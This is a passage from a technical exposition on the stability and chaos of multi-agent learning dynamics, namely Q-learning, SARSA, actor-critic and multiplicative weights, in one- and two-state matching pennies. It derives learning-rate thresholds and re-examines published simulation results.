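Suppose, as in the deterministic limit, that the players complete a large batch of rounds between updates, but that each update now has its full size. Both estimates move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the average rewards, and the log-ratios after the update are

$$u' = (1-\alpha)\,u + \alpha b\,(2q-1), \qquad v' = (1-\alpha)\,v + \alpha b\,(1-2p)$$

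$b$ is $\beta(1-\gamma)$ if the rule multiplies the reward by $1-\gamma$, and $\beta$ if it does not. The factor $1-\alpha$ represents forgetting, which produces the exploration term. The even mix, $u = v = 0$, is still the only fixed point.

Close to it, the same approximation as for the smooth spiral makes the update linear:

$$u' = (1-\alpha)\,u + \tfrac{\alpha b}{2}\,v, \qquad v' = (1-\alpha)\,v - \tfrac{\alpha b}{2}\,u$$

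This amounts to two moves. The pair first moves straight towards the centre, which multiplies its distance $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ by $1-\alpha$. It then moves at right angles to that direction, by $\alpha b/2$ times the old distance. By Pythagoras' theorem, each update multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2b^2/4}$. This is also the modulus of the eigenvalues of the linear map, $(1-\alpha) \pm i\alpha b/2$. The distance shrinks if

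$$(1-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\alpha^2 b^2}{4} < 1, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \alpha < \frac{8}{4+b^2}$$

The inward pull is proportional to $\alpha$ and the overshoot to $\alpha^2$, so the even mix is stable at every $b$ if the learning rate is low enough.

| $b$ | Even mix stable for $\alpha$ below | Updates per turn at that $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every $\alpha$ up to 1 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
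| 3 | 0.62 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 32 |
| 50 | 0.0032 | 79 |

For large $b$ the threshold is close to $8/b^2$, so learners that explore half as much need a learning rate about a quarter as large. The last column shows that a fine time step does not guarantee stability. At $b = 50$ and the threshold learning rate, the learners make 79 small moves per turn, which look like a smooth curve on a plot, but at a slightly higher rate they would spiral outwards. With so little exploration, forgetting only slightly reduces the distance to the fixed point on each turn, so a small overshoot is enough to cancel the reduction.

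This loss of stability, in which a pair of complex eigenvalues passes modulus 1, is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. It can occur at low learning rates when other settings change. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) reports one at $\alpha = 0.01$ and a temperature of 1, as the discount factor rises past about 0.75. In that model, the discount factor affects the stability of the fixed point but not its location.

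### A stable and an unstable run

The threshold at $b = 5$ is 0.28. The table shows runs of the map at $\alpha = 0.2$ and at $\alpha = 0.5$, the setting used in the five rounds played by hand earlier. Both runs start with log-ratios of $-1$ and 1, as those rounds did.

| Update | $p$, $q$ at $\alpha = 0.2$ | Distance | $p$, $q$ at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.27, 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.27, 0.73 | 1.41 |
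| 1 | 0.42, 0.78 | 1.31 | 0.66, 0.84 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.57, 0.76 | 1.21 | 0.88, 0.51 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 0.68, 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.74, 0.13 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 0.73, 0.57 | 1.02 | 0.21, 0.10 | 2.53 |
| 5 | 0.72, 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.07, 0.59 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.30, 0.91 | 2.51 |
| 7 | 0.55, 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.84, 0.90 | 2.74 |
| 8 | 0.44, 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.94, 0.36 | 2.88 |

At $\alpha = 0.2$ the two learners complete one cycle in about 12 updates, after which their distance from the even mix is 0.59, or 42 per cent of its starting value. The smooth equations predict 8 per cent. The learners still converge, but overshooting offsets much of the contraction that exploration produces.

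At $\alpha = 0.5$ the pair moves outwards at first and then stops doing so. Over the five updates after the table ends, the distance stays between 2.6 and 2.9. Forgetting sets an upper limit, since no log-ratio can exceed $b$, which is 5 here. One can also see where the outward motion gives way by following the area of a small patch of starting points. Each update multiplies it by

$$(1-\alpha)^2 + 4\alpha^2b^2\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

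At $\alpha = 0.5$ and $b = 5$ this is above 1 in a region around the even mix, where $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ is greater than 0.03, and below 1 outside it. Overshooting is strongest near the centre because the probabilities respond most to a change in the log-ratios there. When a player is almost certain to show heads, a further rise in its log-ratio hardly changes its play, so the opponent has little to react to. The pair therefore keeps circling at a distance where the two effects balance.

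### Learners that never forget

If the learner forgets nothing, the factor $1-\alpha$ disappears and the map becomes

$$u' = u + s\,(2q-1), \qquad v' = v - s\,(2p-1)$$

with $s$ for the step size. The actor-critic learner of Barfuss and colleagues follows this map in the one-state game, with $s = \alpha b$. In the theory of online learning it is the multiplicative weights update: the player multiplies the weight of each action by $e^{s r}$, where $r$ is the action's average reward, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

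The smooth version of these learners stays on closed loops and preserves area. The map multiplies the area of a small patch by

$$1 + 4s^2\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

which is greater than 1 for every step size, however small, as long as both players mix.

Each trajectory also moves outwards, as shown by the change in the quantity that the smooth flow conserves, $E = -\ln[p(1-p)q(1-q)]$. $E$ is lowest at the even mix and grows without limit as either player becomes predictable. It is strictly convex in $u$ and $v$, so its level curves are strictly convex loops. The flow follows one of these loops, but the map takes a straight step along the tangent, which lies outside the loop except at the point of contact. $E$ therefore rises at every update unless the pair is exactly at the even mix.

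Near the centre, a turn takes about $4\pi/s$ updates and multiplies the distance from the centre by $e^{\pi s/2}$. The distance grows by 17 per cent over 126 updates at $s = 0.1$, and by 1.6 per cent over 1,257 updates at $s = 0.01$. The smooth equations therefore work well for a limited number of turns, which grows as the step shrinks, but they give the wrong long-run behaviour at every constant step size.

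Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved the outward drift for all zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. They showed that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium, which for matching pennies amounts to $E$, never falls. Play moves towards the boundary, where some action has probability zero. Their result also covers players with different step sizes, some decreasing step sizes, a wider family of learning rules and networks of more than two players.

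Independently, in the same year, Cheung proved the drift for constant steps of up to 1/4 with payoffs between $-1$ and 1, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*. He bounded the rise in $E$ at each update from above and below by the variance of a player's payoff across its own actions, which is zero for all players only at an equilibrium. If $E$ stayed below some ceiling, play would stay in a region away from both the equilibrium and the boundary. The rise per update has a positive minimum in that region, so $E$ would soon exceed the ceiling. Therefore, for any positive threshold, at every update after some time, at least one action has a probability below it.

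The action whose probability is near zero changes over time. For two-player zero-sum games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium, Cheung showed that if the step size is small enough, at least two of the probabilities fall below any given level and later climb back above a fixed level, infinitely often. The energy argument cannot describe these excursions in detail because the energy is infinite at every point of the boundary, as *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) points out.

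Average play can still converge to equilibrium when the strategies themselves do not. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, studied gradient descent, a rule under which a player's probability of heads rises in proportion to the accumulated advantage of heads until it reaches 1. With a fixed step in matching pennies, the two players' strategies spiral outwards, and after a finite number of updates at least one player is always playing a single side with certainty. Each rotation adds a roughly constant amount to the energy and takes a number of updates proportional to the energy, so $T$ updates contain a number of rotations proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. They used this to prove that a player's regret, the amount by which the best single action would have beaten its actual play, grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. Regret per round therefore goes to zero, and the average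 strategies converge exactly to one half.

### What "chaos" means in these results

In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) call multiplicative weights with a constant step "Lyapunov chaotic", with matching pennies as their main example. They prove that, if the step $\epsilon$ is small enough, a set of starting points in the space of accumulated payoffs grows exponentially in volume, by a factor of at least $1 + c\,\epsilon^2$ at each update, as long as every trajectory from the set keeps all the players' probabilities above some minimum. The constant $c$ depends on the game and on the minimum. Because a set of large volume cannot have a small diameter, some pairs of trajectories must also separate exponentially. They show that the Lyapunov time, which is how long two trajectories that start a tiny distance apart stay within twice that distance,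 is at most of order $1/\epsilon^2$.

In matching pennies the expansion factor is $1 + 4s^2p(1-p)q(1-q)$, as derived above. At $s = 0.1$, two trajectories near the even mix double their separation in about 550 updates.

This is weaker than the usual sign of chaos, a positive largest Lyapunov exponent on a bounded trajectory, because the accumulated payoffs are unbounded and the theorem applies only while play stays away from the boundary. Each accumulated payoff changes by at most $\epsilon$ per update, so the volume can grow no faster than a power of the number of updates, and exponential growth would eventually exceed that limit. Cheung and Piliouras use this contradiction to prove that trajectories leave the interior, even for step sizes that shrink as one over the square root of time. As play nears the boundary, $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ goes to zero and the expansion factor goes to 1, so in matching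 pennies the long-run average rate of area growth is zero.

The theorem does establish that play is unpredictable on the way out. Cheung and Piliouras distinguish this from the earlier instability results by analogy with the weather, which is unstable because it changes from day to day, while the butterfly effect is a separate property. From nearly identical starts, the range of possible accumulated leads for heads widens exponentially for as long as both players still mix. The players' probabilities need not diverge in the same way, since two very different leads can both mean that a player almost always shows heads.

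Other authors use a stricter definition. A map is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that the orbits of any two come arbitrarily close together and move apart again, infinitely often. Two papers prove this kind of chaos in congestion games, where an action pays less the more players choose it, but neither result covers matching pennies. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three discrete models that all become the replicator equation when the steps shrink. In a congestion game, a biological model of competition converges to equilibrium at every step size, while multiplicative weights becomes Li–Yorke chaotic in almost every such game once the step is large enough. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (Steier, 2026) proves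 Li–Yorke chaos for a two-action congestion game by finding an orbit that repeats every three updates.

### Which two-action games fail to settle

Forgetting keeps trajectories away from the boundary, so a map with forgetting can have bounded chaos in the ordinary sense. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, studied such maps for all two-player games with two actions per player. Their learning rule, experience-weighted attraction, comes from behavioural economics, and one setting of its parameters gives exactly the map above. With payoffs of 1 and 0, their stability condition for that setting reduces to $\alpha \le 8/(4+b^2)$.

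They sorted the games by the players' best replies. In some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, repeatedly eliminating inferior actions leaves a single pair of choices, and learning converges close to that pair. Coordination games have two stable pairs of choices, and the learners end up near one of them. In the third kind, which includes matching pennies, the best replies form a cycle, and play does not converge if learning is fast enough. With enough exploration or small enough payoffs, learners in all three kinds of game settle on mixed play near the centre, which may be far from any Nash equilibrium.

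The stability limit depends on how the learning rule treats rewards. Pangallo and colleagues worked mainly with a cumulative rule like that of Sato and Crutchfield, which adds the whole reward to the fading estimate. For matching pennies, the even mix is then stable only if $\beta \le 2\sqrt{2\alpha-\alpha^2}$. At $\alpha = 0.02$ this means a $\beta$ of at most 0.40, whereas the averaging rule, which also scales the reward by $\alpha$, is stable up to about 19.9. Lowering $\alpha$ lengthens the memory under both rules, which makes the cumulative learner less stable. The averaging learner becomes more stable because its steps also shrink. Whether long memory destabilises learning therefore depends on which rule is used.

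The argument against chaos in smooth planar flows covers all of these games. *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2023) extends it to connected networks of any number of players with two actions each, provided that each player's payoff depends on at most one other player. The argument does not apply to maps, because a map's trajectory jumps from point to point and can cross its earlier path.

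For matching pennies with symmetric payoffs, however, Pangallo and colleagues found little chaos from finite steps alone. In their simulations beyond the threshold, the largest Lyapunov exponent was barely distinguishable from zero, its value for quasi-periodic motion around a closed curve. They found clear chaos when one action had higher stakes than the other. In their main example, player 1 loses 11.8 to player 2 if both choose the first action, 1.8 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.7$ under the cumulative rule, the learners converged for $\beta$ below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.8, their play never repeated, but the exponent stayed near zero. Above 0.8, bands of chaos alternated with periodic cycles.

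### Constant steps that converge

Overshooting comes from acting on payoffs that are one step out of date, so a learner that anticipates the next payoffs can avoid it. In optimistic multiplicative weights, a player replaces the latest average payoffs with twice the latest minus the previous ones, which assumes that the most recent change will continue. Hadiji and Sachs (2026), in *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes*, proved that this method with constant steps converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with finitely many fixed points, if the product of the two players' step sizes, multiplied by the square of the largest payoff, is at most 1/6. This condition depends on the step sizes only through their product, so one player can take large steps if the other takes small ones.

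In matching pennies, subtracting one half from every payoff makes the game zero-sum with a largest payoff of 1/2, and the condition then allows equal steps of up to 0.82. Linearising the optimistic rule at the even mix, as for the plain rule, shows that it is stable for steps up to $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.15, so the proven bound is only slightly conservative.

The correction must be strong enough to stabilize the even mix. If the player adds only a fraction $m$ of the latest change in payoffs, then near the even mix each small step multiplies the squared distance by about $1 + (1-2m)\,s^2/4$. At $m = 0$ this is the drift without the correction, and at $m = 1/2$ the leading terms cancel. Hadiji and Sachs proved that fully mixed equilibria of zero-sum games are unstable for every $m$ up to 1/2. For values between 1/2 and 1 the equilibrium can be locally stable, but their simulations suggest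 that play starting farther away may still not reach it.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, explained the same convergence through the energy, which falls under the optimistic rule but rises under the plain one. Near the boundary it falls very slowly, because it is almost flat in the direction of motion. They ran two games with two actions per player for 1,500 updates at a step size of 0.2. Play converged quickly when the equilibrium was the even mix, and far more slowly when each player's equilibrium put 0.9 on one action and 0.1 on the other. Their guaranteed speed of convergence falls exponentially as the smallest equilibrium probability shrinks, and they proved that no analysis can improve on this dependence. By that measure matching pennies, with both probabilities at one half, is the easiest game with two actions.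 Ordinary Q-learning, SARSA and actor-critic learners do not store the previous payoffs that the optimistic rule uses for its forecast.

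## Numerical experiments with the three learners in the two-state game

In the one-state game, the learning rate and the product $b$ determine whether two Q-learners settle on the even mix. In two-state matching pennies, agent 1's action also determines the next state, which links the strategies in the two states. Barfuss and colleagues derived equations for Q-learning, SARSA and actor-critic learning in games of this kind and iterated them numerically.

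### Earlier models of learning with several states

The first equations for such games described learning automata, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly in response to rewards. In *Switching Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, Vrancx, Tuyls and colleagues (2008) tested their model on two games, each with two agents and two states. Each agent has one automaton per state. Bloembergen and colleagues explain that an automaton updates only when play returns to its state, using the average reward the agent has collected in the meantime. The model divides the strategy space into cells, each with its own replicator equation, and the equation changes when the learners cross from one cell to another.

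The switches produce jumps that real learners do not show. In 2009 Hennes, Tuyls and Rauterberg therefore replaced the cells with the state-coupled replicator equations, which contain the long-run share of rounds that the agents spend in each state. This share determines the average reward that an action leads to and sets the speed of learning, so strategies in a rarely visited state change slowly. In 2010 Hennes, Kaisers and Tuyls derived RESQ-learning, a learning algorithm with exploration, from these equations. Barfuss and colleagues took the two-state game from the 2010 paper.

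All these models assume that agents care about their average reward per round. Q-learning and related algorithms usually discount future rewards, and there was no general method for deriving deterministic equations from such algorithms in games with several states.

### Sending the batch size to infinity

In the batch method of Barfuss and colleagues, an agent averages the TD errors from its $K$ rounds separately for each state and action, so a rare action gets as large an update as a common one.

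As $K$ goes to infinity, the average over sampled rounds becomes an expected value over the opponent's action and the next state. This requires that the agents keep returning to every state whatever strategies they use. The three parts of the TD error then change as follows.

The reward becomes $R_{sa}$, the average reward of action $a$ in state $s$ against the opponent's present strategy.

The value of the next state becomes exact. During an infinite batch an agent has time to learn what each state is worth under the current strategies, so Barfuss and colleagues replace the table entries with the true values. These satisfy

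$$V_s = (1-\gamma)\,R_s + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V_{s'}$$

where $R_s$ is the agent's average reward in state $s$ and $P(s' \mid s)$ the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$.

Q-learning and SARSA subtract the old estimate, which dates from before the batch and so is not averaged. It can be recovered from the agent's probabilities. As in the continuous-time derivation, it equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln X_{sa}$ plus a constant that cancels, where $X_{sa}$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The actor-critic learner instead subtracts the value of the state, which is the same for both actions and therefore cancels too.

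The TD errors in the deterministic limit are therefore

$$\delta^{\text{Q}}_{sa} = (1-\gamma)R_{sa} + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\max_b Q_{s'b} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln X_{sa}$$

$$\delta^{\text{SARSA}}_{sa} = (1-\gamma)R_{sa} + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{s'} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln X_{sa}$$

$$\delta^{\text{AC}}_{sa} = (1-\gamma)R_{sa} + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{s'}$$

where $Q_{s'b}$ is the true value of taking action $b$ in state $s'$ under the current strategies. An update multiplies each probability $X_{sa}$ by $e^{\alpha\beta\delta_{sa}}$ and rescales, so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

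An algorithm that follows these equations needs two tables. Barfuss (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit*, built such a Q-learner, with one table for estimating values within a batch and another, fixed until the batch ends, for choosing actions. In the two-state game, larger batches brought its path closer to that of the equations. Ordinary Q-learning has one table and no batches, so it may not follow the same path.

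### The term that actor-critic learners lack

The term $-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln X_{sa}$ is the exploration term from the continuous-time equations, here applied to a game with states. Barfuss and colleagues also describe its pull towards the even mix as forgetting.

A numerical example shows how strong it can be. In all their matching-pennies runs, agent 1 starts with a probability of 0.01 for action 1 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2, while agent 2 starts with 0.99 and 0.4. Agent 1 almost always plays action 2 in state 1, which loses there and also keeps play in that state. The pair would spend 98.6 per cent of rounds in state 1 with these strategies, and agent 1 would win about 2.6 per cent of all rounds. The parts of agent 1's TD errors in state 1, at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 5$, are:

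| Part of the TD error | Action 1 | Action 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.098 |
| Next state, Q-learning | 0.123 | 0.158 | −0.035 |
| Next state, SARSA and actor-critic | 0.076 | 0.023 | 0.054 |
| Forgetting, Q-learning and SARSA only | 0.921 | 0.002 | 0.919 |

All three learners shift towards action 1, as they should. The total difference is 0.15 for actor-critic, 0.98 for Q-learning and 1.07 for SARSA. Forgetting accounts for most of the gap between actor-critic and the other two, because at this point Q-learning and SARSA agents would move towards the even mix whatever the rewards were.

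The table also shows how Q-learning and SARSA differ. Agent 1 could win 99 per cent of its rounds in state 1 by playing action 1. Q-learning values a state by the agent's best action, so it gives state 1 a high value, and going back there raises its estimate of action 2. SARSA values a state by the actions the agent actually takes, and since agent 1 nearly always loses in state 1, SARSA gives it a low value.

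In this example, the strategies in state 2 would change very slowly at first under the state-coupled equations, because the agents are in that state in only 1.4 per cent of rounds. In the batch limit, the agents learn at the same speed in both states.

### What the runs showed

Both agents used the same parameters, with $\beta = 5$. Barfuss and colleagues combined a low and a high learning rate with a low and a high discount factor. They recorded a fixed point once the probabilities changed by less than one millionth from one update to the next.

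| $\gamma$ | $\alpha$ | Q-learning and SARSA | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | Even mix in both states after about 600 updates | Looks chaotic |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | Periodic cycle around the even mix | Swings near the edges, then stops at a corner |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | Even mix | Looks chaotic |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Even mix, much sooner | Looks chaotic |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, each learner's paths at the two learning rates had similar shapes and differed mainly in speed. The actor-critic paths grew less alike over time, which is consistent with chaotic motion.

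They also varied $\gamma$ in small steps at $\alpha = 0.8$, and $\alpha$ at $\gamma = 0.1$, to see what happens between these settings. For each setting they discarded the first 100,000 updates and plotted the next 1,000. They fit the four probabilities on one axis by combining them into the number $8X^2_{21} + 4X^1_{21} + 2X^2_{11} + X^1_{11}$, where the superscript is the agent and the subscripts are the state and the action. This number is 7.5 at the even mix and a whole number from 0 to 15 at a corner, where each agent plays a single action with certainty in each state.

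With Q-learning and SARSA at $\alpha = 0.8$, the plots show a cycle of four points at low $\gamma$. At somewhat higher $\gamma$, the learners visit many points around the even mix. These points move closer to the mix as $\gamma$ rises, and from slightly above $\gamma = 0.5$ the learners converge. Lowering $\alpha$ with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.1 produces the same sequence. The largest Lyapunov exponent is clearly negative for the four-point cycle, close to zero where the learners visit many points, and negative again once they converge. The exponents of Q-learning and SARSA are almost identical.

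The actor-critic learners were usually at one of the 16 corners, and Barfuss and colleagues found no pattern in which one. At low $\alpha$, some pairs moved periodically instead, with no pattern in which values of $\alpha$ led to this. The largest Lyapunov exponent was positive at every setting and tended to fall as $\gamma$ rose and as $\alpha$ fell.

### Comparing SARSA with the one-state threshold

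The stability condition for the one-state game, $\alpha < 8/(4+b^2)$ with $b = \beta(1-\gamma)$, predicts most of the SARSA results. Barfuss and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their equations allow it.

In both states, action 1 takes agent 1 to state 2 and action 2 takes it to state 1. The future therefore affects agent 1's choice only through the difference between the values of the two states, which is

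$$V_2 - V_1 = \frac{(1-\gamma)(R_2 - R_1)}{1-\gamma(x_2 - x_1)}$$

where $x_s$ is agent 1's probability of action 1 in state $s$. With $y_s$ for agent 2's probability, agent 1's average rewards are

$$R_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2x_1-1)(2y_1-1), \qquad R_2 = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12(2x_2-1)(2y_2-1)$$

Each reward differs from one half by a product of two biases. If all four probabilities are within 0.05 of one half, the immediate advantage of an action can be as large as 0.1, but $R_1$ and $R_2$ are within 0.005 of one half. The link between the states is therefore negligible near the even mix, where SARSA learners behave as if they were playing two separate games of matching pennies. The one-state condition applies to each game.

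At $\alpha = 0.8$ the condition requires $b$ to be below $\sqrt 6$, or about 2.45. With $\beta = 5$ this means a discount factor above 0.51, which agrees with the observed value of slightly more than 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the condition gives a maximum learning rate of 0.33, so $\alpha = 0.02$ should lead to convergence and $\alpha = 0.8$ should not. At $\gamma = 0.9$, where $b = 0.5$, the even mix is stable at every learning rate up to 1.

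The calculated speed of convergence also agrees with the results of Barfuss and colleagues. At $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, each update near the even mix multiplies the distance from it by 0.981. The log-ratios in state 1 start at a distance of 6.5, and the changes in probability fall below one millionth when the distance is about 0.00008. This takes about 590 updates, and Barfuss and colleagues report about 600. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the same calculation gives about 500 updates for $\alpha = 0.02$ and about a dozen for $\alpha = 0.8$. These counts differ by a factor close to 40, the ratio of the learning rates, and Barfuss and colleagues found roughly the same factor between the two timescales.

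The argument does not quite hold for Q-learning. The best action in a state becomes more valuable whichever way the opponent leans, so the values Q-learning uses change in proportion to the size of the opponent's bias, not to a product of two biases. This makes the link between the states matter even close to the even mix. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the link can increase the effect of the immediate reward on agent 1 by up to about a quarter. The threshold therefore does not explain why the two learners' exponents nearly coincide in the experiments.

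### The four-point cycle

One can also calculate the cycle. At $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, leaving out the weak link between the states, the log-ratios in state 1 follow

$$u' = 0.2\,u + 3.6\,(2y_1-1), \qquad v' = 0.2\,v - 3.6\,(2x_1-1)$$

This map has a stable cycle in which each update turns the point $(u,v)$ by exactly 90 degrees about the even mix.

| Step in the cycle | Agent 1's probability of action 1 | Agent 2's probability of action 1 | Agent 1's chance of winning |
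|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.15 |

At each step, one agent plays the best reply to the strategy its opponent has just used, but by then the opponent has changed its strategy. A small displacement from the cycle shrinks by about a quarter per update, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of −0.28. This agrees with the clearly negative exponents in the experiment.

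Barfuss and colleagues note that the average reward on the cycle is about 0.5, the same as at the fixed point, and that the learners reach it sooner. They suggest that cycles might therefore be good enough for some applications. That depends on whether the application only needs fairness on average over the cycle, because an agent's chance of winning switches between 85 and 15 per cent at every update.

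The calculation also explains the many points at intermediate $\gamma$. When the even mix has just become unstable at $\alpha = 0.8$, one turn around it takes about 4.6 updates. Since this is not a whole number, the points do not repeat after one turn, and over time they fill a closed curve. The Lyapunov exponent of such motion is zero. As $\gamma$ falls, the curve grows and each turn takes fewer updates. With the states still unlinked, once $\gamma$ is below roughly 0.12, each turn takes exactly four updates.

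At $\gamma = 0.1$, convergence is slow even at the $\alpha$ where it is fastest. The exponent at the even mix is −0.02 at $\alpha = 0.02$ and never falls below −0.09, whereas it is −1.26 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. This is why the exponents in the experiment fell much less at low $\alpha$ than at high $\gamma$.

### Why a higher discount factor helps

Agents with a higher discount factor settle more easily in these runs because of how the rewards are scaled, not because they are farsighted. Barfuss and colleagues multiply every reward by $1-\gamma$, which keeps all values between 0 and 1 whatever the discount factor. Agent 2's actions never change the state, so a higher $\gamma$ only shrinks the difference in reward between its two actions, while the forgetting term stays the same size. Going from $\gamma = 0.1$ to $\gamma = 0.9$ makes rewards nine times weaker relative to forgetting,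 as if $\beta$ had dropped from 4.5 to 0.5 in a game where future rewards don't count.

Some learners, like that of Geng and colleagues, lack the factor $1-\gamma$. For SARSA without it, $b$ equals $\beta$ at every discount factor. With $\beta = 5$ the threshold would then be 0.28, and a pair with $\alpha = 0.8$ would not settle at any $\gamma$. Reproducing the runs at $\gamma = 0.9$ without the factor would require lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 0.5.

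Barfuss and colleagues make the related point that $\beta$ has to be chosen with the size of the rewards in mind, because it multiplies a reward to give the logarithm of a probability. In their equations that size includes the factor $1-\gamma$, so changing $\gamma$ while keeping $\beta$ fixed also changes the amount of exploration. To isolate the effect of foresight, one would have to raise $\beta$ in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Foresight would then have no effect on stability for SARSA learners near the even mix.

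### Actor-critic learners at the corner

In the run at $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the actor-critic pair stopped at a corner where, according to Barfuss and colleagues, agent 1 received a reward of 1 and agent 2 received 0. They explain that agent 2 does not switch, although its TD error favours the other action, because the update multiplies that action's probability, which is 0 and therefore stays 0.

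That is true of a pair exactly at a corner, but the equations never take a pair there. Rewards and values lie between 0 and 1, so no log-ratio can change by more than $\alpha\beta$ per update, which is 4 in this run. If a pair starts with a positive probability of every action, those probabilities therefore remain positive after any finite number of updates.

A pair that starts away from the corners also can't converge to one, because at least one agent moves away from each of the 16 corners. If agent 2 always loses in one of the states at a corner, its other action would win there. Its choice doesn't affect the next state, so its log-ratio moves away from the corner by $\alpha\beta(1-\gamma)$ at every update. If agent 2 wins in both states, agent 1's reward is 0 everywhere, so both states have value 0 for agent 1, and it gains by switching its action in either.

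One possible reason the simulated pair stopped is the test for a fixed point. When state 1 is iterated alone from the paper's starting point, with steps of $\alpha\beta(1-\gamma) = 3.6$, agent 2's log-ratio goes from 4.6 to 9.9 in two updates and to −17.2 after ten. Agent 1's is 13.0 after five updates and −20.1 after sixteen. Once all four log-ratios are beyond about 14 in either direction, the probabilities change by less than a millionth per update even while the log-ratios move by 3.6, so the pair passes the test although it is still moving. An agent with a log-ratio of 37 and a steady incentive to switch would be back at even odds after about ten updates.

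Rounding is another possible reason. Double-precision arithmetic rounds a probability to 1 if it is within about $10^{-16}$ of 1, which corresponds to a log-ratio of 37. A program that stores only the larger probability would then treat the other as 0 and freeze the agent. A program that stores both can represent probabilities down to about $10^{-324}$, or a log-ratio of about 745. In the one-state approximation, the highest log-ratio on each lap after $n$ updates is roughly $\alpha\beta(1-\gamma)\sqrt{2n}$. At these settings it passes 37 after about 50 updates and 745 after about 21,000. The plots start after 100,000 updates, so rounding could have frozen the pair by then in either kind of program.

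At $\alpha = 0.02$ the same formula gives a log-ratio of only about 40 after 100,000 updates, so a program that stores both probabilities would not freeze. By then a log-ratio would take about 450 updates to rise from zero to its peak and as many to return, so an agent would keep to one action for about 900 updates at a time. In 1,000 updates, the plot would show only one or two changes of action for each agent in each state. Since the plot shows only which points the pair visited, this could look like the periodic motion that Barfuss and colleagues saw at some low learning rates. These are only estimates because they leave out the link between the states. One could test the explanation by iterating the log-ratios instead of the probabilities in the paper's Python code, *wbarfuss/DetRL* (2018), since log-ratios of a few hundred or a few thousand cause no rounding problem.

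The description of the corner also conflicts with the rules of the game. According to Barfuss and colleagues, agent 1 always plays action 1 in state 1 and has thus trapped the pair in state 2, where agent 1 plays action 2 and agent 2 plays action 1. But under their transition rule, agent 1's action 2 in state 2 leads back to state 1, so with these strategies the pair alternates between the two states. Agent 1 could still win every round, but only if agent 2 also plays action 1 in state 1.

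If the pair were trapped in state 2, agent 1 would have to play action 1 there, and agent 2 would lose with action 2. In that case the description has both action labels for state 2 reversed. With either labelling, agent 2 loses every round and has a reason to switch, so the argument against a true fixed point still holds.

The corners also affect the Lyapunov exponents. Barfuss and colleagues calculated these from the matrix of derivatives of one update, which describes how the update stretches small displacements in every direction. They multiplied these matrices along the trajectory and averaged the rate of stretching. At a corner where agent 2 loses, each update multiplies a small displacement by $e^{\alpha\beta(1-\gamma)}$, so a pair stuck there has an exponent of at least $\alpha\beta(1-\gamma)$ even though it does not move. At $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ this lower bound is 3.6.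 The bound falls as $\gamma$ rises and as $\alpha$ falls, as the measured exponents did.

The positive exponents are therefore poor evidence of chaos where the learners stay at a corner. Barfuss and colleagues conclude that actor-critic play seems chaotic at all four combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, but in their run at $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.8$ the learners eventually stopped moving. The runs at $\alpha = 0.02$, which kept moving irregularly, are better evidence. Barfuss and colleagues leave a closer study of the actor-critic learner to later work.

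Whether the lack of forgetting is a handicap depends on the game. Forgetting pulls learners towards the even mix, which is the equilibrium in matching pennies. Barfuss and colleagues also ran the three learners on a two-state prisoner's dilemma whose best joint outcome lies at a corner, and there the actor-critic learners found the most rewarding solution more often than the other two.

### Large $\beta$ turns SARSA into actor-critic

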